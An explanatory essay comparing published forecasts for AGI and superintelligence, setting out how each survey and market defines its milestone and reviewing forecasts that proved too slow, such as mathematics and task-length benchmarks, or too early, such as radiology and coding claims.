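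To count as weakly general, a single system must pass for a person in a typed conversation with judges, score 90% on a test of common sense about pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (the American college entrance exam), and explore the whole of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. Current models can do far harder mathematics than the SAT requires. But the rules limit a system's training data to fewer than ten SAT papers, and a model trained on much of the internet exceeds that limit by a wide margin. Somebody also has to hold the conversation test under suitable rules. Forecasters on this question are therefore partly predicting whether anyone will run the right tests and how strictly a moderator will read the rules.

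A median also tends to move later because time passes. If at the start of 2025 you thought a milestone was certain to arrive within six years, and equally likely at any time in that period, your median would be the end of 2027. If it still hadn't arrived two years later, you would spread the probability over the remaining four years, and your median would move to the end of 2028 even though you hadn't become more sceptical about AI.

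### What each definition requires

The table lists the milestones by date. The 2050 date assumes that the panel's majority agrees before 2100.

| Forecast | What the machine must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Typed conversation, common sense, school mathematics and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | A two-hour conversation with expert judges, exam questions in many subjects, programming, and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
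| AI Impacts, every task | Beat people at every task, and cost less | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat 90% of professionals at most tasks in every desk job, at up to five times the cost | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Beat people at every occupation, and cost less | 2098 |

A system on general sale in 2030 might do 95% of the desk work in every occupation better than nine out of ten professionals, but cost twice as much as they do and have no body. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it would be AGI as soon as most panelists agreed that it qualified. It would fail the AI Impacts definition because it is too expensive and can't repair a pipe, and the harder Metaculus definition because it can't assemble the model car. If good, cheap robots took another fifteen years, AGI would arrive in about 2030 by the institute's definition and in 2045 or later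 by AI Impacts', even if everyone agreed on what the system could do.

The definitions don't explain all the differences. The institute's system is easier to build than AI Impacts' machine that beats people at every task, and the institute asked sixteen months later, after a lot of progress. Both facts should make its date earlier, but it is eight years later. The rest of the difference presumably comes from who answered and how the institute asked. AI Impacts surveys only people who publish AI research, while the institute's panel includes economists and others who may know less about AI but more about how slowly workplaces change.

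Even specialists mix up the definitions. In their summary, Sarma and colleagues correctly define AI Impacts' milestone as machines outperforming people at every task. Later they attach the dates forecast for that milestone to a much weaker definition from another survey, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Someone who read only the later passage would conclude that AI researchers expect ordinary human-level AI in the 2040s, but AI Impacts asked about the stronger milestone.

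None of these dates is for a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. The weakest definition requires much less, and the others require robotics, low costs or professional skill. The Cybernews poll used a definition closer to general reasoning. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. In that poll, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already existed, but only a much larger survey could show whether that view is common.

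### Dates for superintelligence

Forecasters ask about superintelligence much less often. Cybernews asked about it separately, defining it as a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. About six people (5.9%) said it already existed, while 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

Surveys have occasionally asked how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of researchers how long it would take to get from a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person to one that greatly surpassed every person in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would take two years or less and a 75% chance of thirty years or less. AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2022, and its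 respondents gave about 10% for two years and 60% for thirty.

These respondents expected much slower progress than the AI Futures Project forecasts, in which superintelligence follows automated research within a few years at most. But most of them had never seen an AI system do any research, and opinions may have changed since. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they disagreed about when it would happen.

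Adding thirty years to 2042 or 2050 would also give too late a date for superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom's interval starts from a machine that matches a typical worker, whereas the machine in the AI Impacts question already beats people at everything and only needs a large enough margin to count as superintelligent. 2042 is therefore closer to a forecast of superintelligence than of AGI, and sceptics who cite it as the date for AGI overstate the survey's support for their case.

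### Forecasts that were too slow

The most embarrassing recent case is the Riemann Hypothesis, which was proved in November. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a $1 million prize each, by the end of 2026. Shortly before the proof, Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

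Forecasters on Metaculus did no better. Mowshowitz reports that their date for the hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. He points out that many users don't update their forecasts, so active forecasters probably had a somewhat earlier date. Claude itself gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days and described any figure above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

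A single surprise doesn't show that forecasters are biased, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Showing bias takes a run of errors in the same direction, and there are some signs of one. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI no more than about a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040. In spring 2026, the institute asked for the longest task, by METR's measure, that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, when the record was 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

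The same experts didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably until 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. Even at METR's slowest measured rate, one doubling every 196 days, that would take until early 2027. So the experts were implicitly predicting a sharp slowdown, or hadn't worked out what the trend implied. Their forecast may still technically prove right, since METR's current tasks can't measure very long horizons reliably.

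These errors are not independent, because they all concern mathematics or software and come from about a year in which reasoning models improved quickly. They are better evidence that forecasters underestimated this kind of progress than that they underestimate progress in general.

Traders may have overcorrected after the proof. P versus NP, another of the Millennium problems, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the market's price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. He thinks 5% was too low and the jump was an overreaction. Such a large change in a week suggests that the earlier price was based on little evidence, and perhaps the later one was too.

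### Forecasts that were too early

Most of the older mistaken forecasts expected progress too soon. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Many executives were also wrong about how soon driverless cars would be everywhere.

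More recent predictions by company leaders have also been too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Even at Anthropic this took until 2026. Barfield also quotes him as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The year is almost over and AGI has not obviously arrived, but the prediction can't be proved wrong because he said only that it "could".

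In these examples, people predicted dates that were too late for tasks that a program can check and too early for whole jobs or general ability. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and driving requires handling rare situations for which there is little data. A few chosen examples are weak evidence of a pattern, but this one fits the uneven abilities of current systems.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the forecasts of people with short and long AGI timelines on the same questions about 2025. People who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant.

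That result makes sense if both sides expect similar benchmark scores but disagree about what follows from them, as in Epoch AI's example of Lifland and the more sceptical Erdil. If that is the disagreement, another year of accurate benchmark forecasts won't settle it. Sarma and colleagues mention a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured debate.

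### Whether the methods support each other

Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, which they consider a stronger signal than any one method could give. The best-known of those models is Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, which estimates when developers will have enough computing power to match a reference point such as the human brain. Its original median was about 2050. With newer data on algorithms and spending, similar calculations give dates around 2030.

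Each method has a different weakness. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and Cotra's approach assumes that matching it would be enough. Extending a trend can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Company spending is another possible signal, since firms are betting hundreds of billions of dollars, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest spenders also make some of the boldest predictions. These companies may be spending mainly because they fear a competitor will get there first.

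The people using these methods don't work independently, so agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than their different weaknesses would suggest. A researcher answering a survey has probably seen METR's chart, a Metaculus user reads the surveys, and all of them noticed ChatGPT. The shared shift towards earlier dates shows that informed people have changed their minds, for reasons that may well be good, but it should not count as three separate confirmations.

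### What each side can claim

Sceptics can fairly say that most specialists who answer these surveys don't expect a machine to outperform professionals at nearly everything within five years. On the institute's figures, the chance that AGI will be recognised by 2039 is only about one in five. Sceptics can also say that few researchers think more computing power is enough by itself, although the companies now disagree with this much less than they did.

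Experts have not ruled out superintelligence in the near term. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, which is a large probability for such a big change. The date by which they give it a 50% chance has since moved five years earlier.

Those who expect superintelligence soon can point to that movement and to how badly forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics. They can also say that the institute's panel finished answering nine days before OpenAI announced its counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, so it had seen none of the year's famous results. But correcting for those errors doesn't produce a date of 2027 or 2028, because a forecaster whose date for a theorem was fifteen years too late may not be as far off about when a machine could run a hospital.

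The institute has begun asking its panel old questions again. If it repeats the AGI question, the new answers will show how much the proofs changed the panelists' expectations about work that no program can check.
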